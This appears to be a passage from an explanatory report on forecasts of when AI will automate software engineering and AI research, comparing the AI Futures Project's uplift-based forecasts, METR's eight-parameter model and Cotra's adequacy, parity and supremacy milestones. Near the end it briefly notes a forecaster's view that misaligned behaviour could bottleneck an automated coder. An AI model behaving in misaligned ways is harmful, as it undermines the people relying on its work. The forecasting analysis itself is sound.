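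The date then depends heavily on whether the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace or speeds up. The AI Futures Project argued that it must speed up, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an unlimited horizon, and steady doubling never reaches one. A reader with a physics background replied that an unlimited horizon is unnecessary, because an engineer's whole career contains perhaps ten years of actual software engineering, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing only the assumption about the pace of doubling could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

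In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecast extrapolates (uplift − 1). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. By these estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

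The present level of uplift is very uncertain. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey, but people probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only the starting point.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed to reach 20 | Automated coder arrives |
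|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

Raising the target from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three and a half months to the forecast. In this method, the forecast depends more on the estimate of today's uplift than on the exact threshold.

The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that might correspond to an automated coder. One reader trusted this method least because adoption or financing can raise revenue without any improvement in ability. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

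The April update moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. A reader of the August post quoted the uplift version with his settings, which had a median of October 2027, a 10 per cent chance of arrival by November 2026 and a 90 per cent chance by May 2031. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. Since August these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Cotra made a similar assumption when she set aside events that might halt research.

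The group has also become less sure that training compute is the right measure of progress. By default, its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The August update calls the idea that one amount of training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught". The model still uses a fixed formula to convert between compute and ability, so effective compute remains in the calculation, but the evidence for the forecast date comes mostly from what AI systems do.

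### METR's simpler model

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was hard to understand and too sensitive to time horizons. In February 2026 he published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which has eight. Its target is the automation of more than 99 per cent of the work in AI research and development. Compute determines the automated share through an S-shaped curve:

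share automated = 1 / (1 + (E / effective compute)^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v determines how quickly that share rises afterwards. Kwa guessed that going from 50 to 73 per cent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and that AI could already do 25 to 50 per cent of the work in January 2026. Physical compute initially grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold.

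Using the middle of each range, going from 37.5 to 99 per cent takes about two million times as much effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, that would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The median in Kwa's simulations is 2032. They also include the slower growth he expects in chip supply after 2029, AI's help with research, and the increasing difficulty of finding better algorithms.

Kwa deliberately made some assumptions that delay the date. In his model, AI never does 100 per cent of the work, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, so the tasks left to people limit the speed of research. If AI does 99 per cent of the work almost instantly and people concentrate on the remaining 1 per cent, their labour becomes 100 times as productive. To push the date past 2036, Kwa had to assume both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research.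 But he worked on the model for only about 15 hours and called its inputs "basically educated guesses".

### What happens if the people leave

Cotra had proposed a related test earlier in 2026. Take whichever AI company is in the lead and imagine that it fires all its technical staff. If its progress on relevant benchmarks slows by less than 25 per cent, AI research is fully automated. In a later post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the 25 per cent threshold arbitrary and described three milestones that apply to any sector:

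- Adequacy is the first time that removing all the people would cost less than 100 per cent of output, because the machines can produce something on their own.
- Parity is the first time that removing the AI would slow the sector down more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first time that removing the people would raise output.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because without people to run them, tractors and harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve. Chess is past supremacy, because a person who works with a chess program adds expense without improving its play.

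Suppose a company's staff and AI together make 100 units of research progress a month. The table gives invented figures for five dates, showing how much of that progress would remain if the company lost either its staff or its AI.

| Date | Left without people | Left without AI | Lost without people | Lost without AI | Latest milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50% | None |
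| B | 5 | 30 | 95% | 70% | Adequacy |
| C | 40 | 10 | 60% | 90% | Parity |
| D | 80 | 4 | 20% | 96% | Cotra's 25 per cent test |
| E | 110 | 2 | None (gains 10%) | 98% | Supremacy |

The two losses need not add up to 100 per cent, because people and AI make each other more productive. On date B, the company would lose most of its progress if it lost either its people or its AI.

The automated coder is roughly parity for software engineering, since the company compares losing its engineers with losing its AI. Coding uplift measures only the effect of losing the AI. An uplift of 20 means that engineers without AI would produce 5 per cent as much, but it doesn't measure what the AI would produce without engineers. Uplift can be high even when a technology produces nothing on its own. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without farm machinery, an uplift of more than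 10, yet the machines can't farm at all without people.

A reader of the August forecast made the same objection. If AI multiplies a programmer's output, he wrote, the output is still zero when there are no programmers, so evidence of AI working independently should count for much more. A defender of the method replied that AI is doing a growing share of coding work and will eventually do all of it, so uplift indicates how close that point is. This reply is reasonable if the last tasks are somewhat harder versions of the earlier ones, but not if they are different in kind, such as deciding what to build or noticing that a project has gone wrong.

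METR's target also measures something different from Cotra's milestones. Kwa assumes that extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another, so if AI does 99 per cent of the tasks and the people leave, research stops. In his model, a company can multiply its researchers' labour a hundredfold without reaching even adequacy.

### How the new tests compare with the 2020 one

Cotra's 2020 test is whether adding a finished model to the economy of 2020 would make that economy double within a few years. The new tests instead remove people or AI from a company as it is at the time. Researchers can approximate removing AI by comparing programmers who use it with programmers who don't, as METR did. Removing people is impractical, because, as Cotra points out, no company would hand over its research when AI could only just manage it. AI could therefore reach adequacy without anybody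 noticing.

The new tests also cover some factors that the 2020 definition left to separate assumptions. A company that imagines losing its engineers has to consider how many copies of the AI it can run and what they cost. Adoption is also less of a problem, because AI companies are quick to use their own products. However, the baseline changes with the company's habits. A firm whose engineers have forgotten how to work without AI would lose more by giving it up, so it could reach parity partly because it had become dependent on AI. The 2020 test avoided this by fixing the economy at one date.

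Choosing a single sector makes the target clearer, but the definitions of the automated coder and of parity in AI research do not include economic growth, so a company could reach either milestone while the world economy grew at 3 per cent.

### From faster AI research to a changed economy

Cotra's argument for connecting the two starts from parity in AI research, when AI would supply the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands who work on AI today. She expects this to speed up progress so much that supremacy in AI research follows within a year. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills from far less data than current systems need, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. It could then take over AI production, her term for everything needed to make and run AI, from power plants to chip factories. By the time AI production worked better without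 people, she thinks, AI would outdo them at almost any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge.

In 2020, Cotra thought a transformative model would need to be able to learn efficiently, but in 2022 she decided that the first ones might not need this ability. In the 2026 argument, automated researchers discover efficient learning along the way.

How much the extra researchers would speed up progress depends partly on whether labour or compute limits AI research, which is disputed. In Kwa's model, research output is proportional to labour raised to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35, with the rest depending on compute. Going from thousands of researchers to millions, a thousandfold increase, would by itself raise output between 2-fold and 11-fold, or about 4-fold with middle values. His simulations show 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, but he notes that growth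 in compute contributes more to this than growth in labour.

The estimate may be too low because Kwa doesn't model research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments. Lifland estimates that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times as much as the typical researcher's. An AI whose taste was better than any human's could get more out of the same chips, and Kwa accepts that progress after automation could then be faster than his model predicts.

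The AI Futures Project's August forecast has somewhat slower progress after the automated coder, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms. The next stage is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead assumed that reaching this stage would take at least six months, since some steps have to happen one after another. In most simulations he also capped the time at two, five or ten years, because AI would probably speed up chip-making, which the model leaves out. These limits are guesses, and they span most of the range that matters for a forecast.

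The weakest step is from research to production. Cotra thinks that once AI can learn physical skills, the rest is mainly installing it in enough places and building enough robots. But factories, mines and power stations take years to build, and the first robots must be built in factories that people run. Until robots do most physical work, the calculation based on Trammell and Korinek's model gives growth of a little over 3 per cent a year, far below the 32 per cent in Cotra's definition. Kwa describes the AI his model predicts for 2035 as "clearly transformative", but the model doesn't include the economy, so that is his own judgment about what so much AI research would lead to.

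### How the definition changes a short forecast

Cotra warns that when somebody expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. For example, she guesses that AI will reach adequacy in AI research in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, so supremacy is two to three times as far away as adequacy.

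METR's curve makes the effect easier to calculate. The table uses the middle values from before and keeps effective compute growing 13-fold a year.

| Share of AI research automated | How much further human labour goes | Years from January 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.6 | August 2026 |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.0 | January 2029 |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.8 | Autumn 2029 |
| 99% | 100 times | 5.7 | Autumn 2031 |
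| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 8.2 | Spring 2034 |

Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent nearly doubles the wait, and raising it to 99.9 per cent nearly triples it. In Cotra's 2020 forecast, an extra order of magnitude in the training requirement added 2.6 years to a wait of about 30 years, a small change compared with her other uncertainties. The same 2.6 years would lengthen a 5.7-year wait by nearly half.

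Kokotajlo's October 2027 median for the automated coder is four years earlier than METR's autumn 2031 date for 99 per cent automation. But his automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, which METR's curve reaches at 95 per cent automation, in autumn 2029. Nearly half of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of target. The comparison is approximate, because his target covers programming while METR's covers all of AI research.

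Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also separated these stages, with a similar effect. Extrapolating METR's time horizons suggested that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability in about four years. Automating all research engineering might take another two years, and automating the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half. A forecaster with the same view of the future could therefore have quoted four years or more than seven for "automated AI research", depending on which stage the term referred to.

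The required reliability makes as large a difference. In 2026 Redwood Research expected that by the end of the year AI would have a time horizon of years to decades at 50 per cent reliability on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 per cent reliability, it expected a horizon of hours or days.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

Cotra did not think AI had reached adequacy in AI research when she wrote the post. She expected that if teams of agents replaced all the people, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not confident in this view, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still move the field forward a little over several years. She would not have been very surprised to learn that AI had already reached the milestone.

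OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI said that people were still central to AI development.

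These rates are consistent with Cotra's view. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row and nobody corrects failures. Agents that succeed at 46 per cent of tasks would finish about one project in 2,400, and agents that succeed at 79 per cent would finish about one in 11. Agents could do much better by retrying, but only when they can detect a failure, which is easier when code crashes than when an experiment tests the wrong thing.

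OpenAI's figure also differs from the automated share in METR's model because it covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, presumably including many they expected to go well, and leaves out work that takes weeks. The trend is still informative. On an S-shaped curve like METR's, going from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months is about twice as fast as Kwa's middle values imply. At that pace the success rate would reach 99 per cent around the middle of 2029, but two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and longer tasks would still remain to be automated.

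Evidence on the automated coder is less direct. Epoch AI had language models estimate how much effort the changes to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, would have taken. The share of contributors' working days with a high estimated effort rose from 7 per cent in late 2025 to 25 per cent in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI considered this suggestive, but not causal, evidence that AI had made the engineers more productive, because nobody knows how long they would have needed without it.

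Research taste may be advancing faster than forecasters expected. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert researchers on tasks with checkable answers. He took this as a sign that human-level coding was also closer, but thought that poor judgment and misaligned behaviour could become the bottleneck for an automated coder. If judgment and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift would grow more slowly than it does now.
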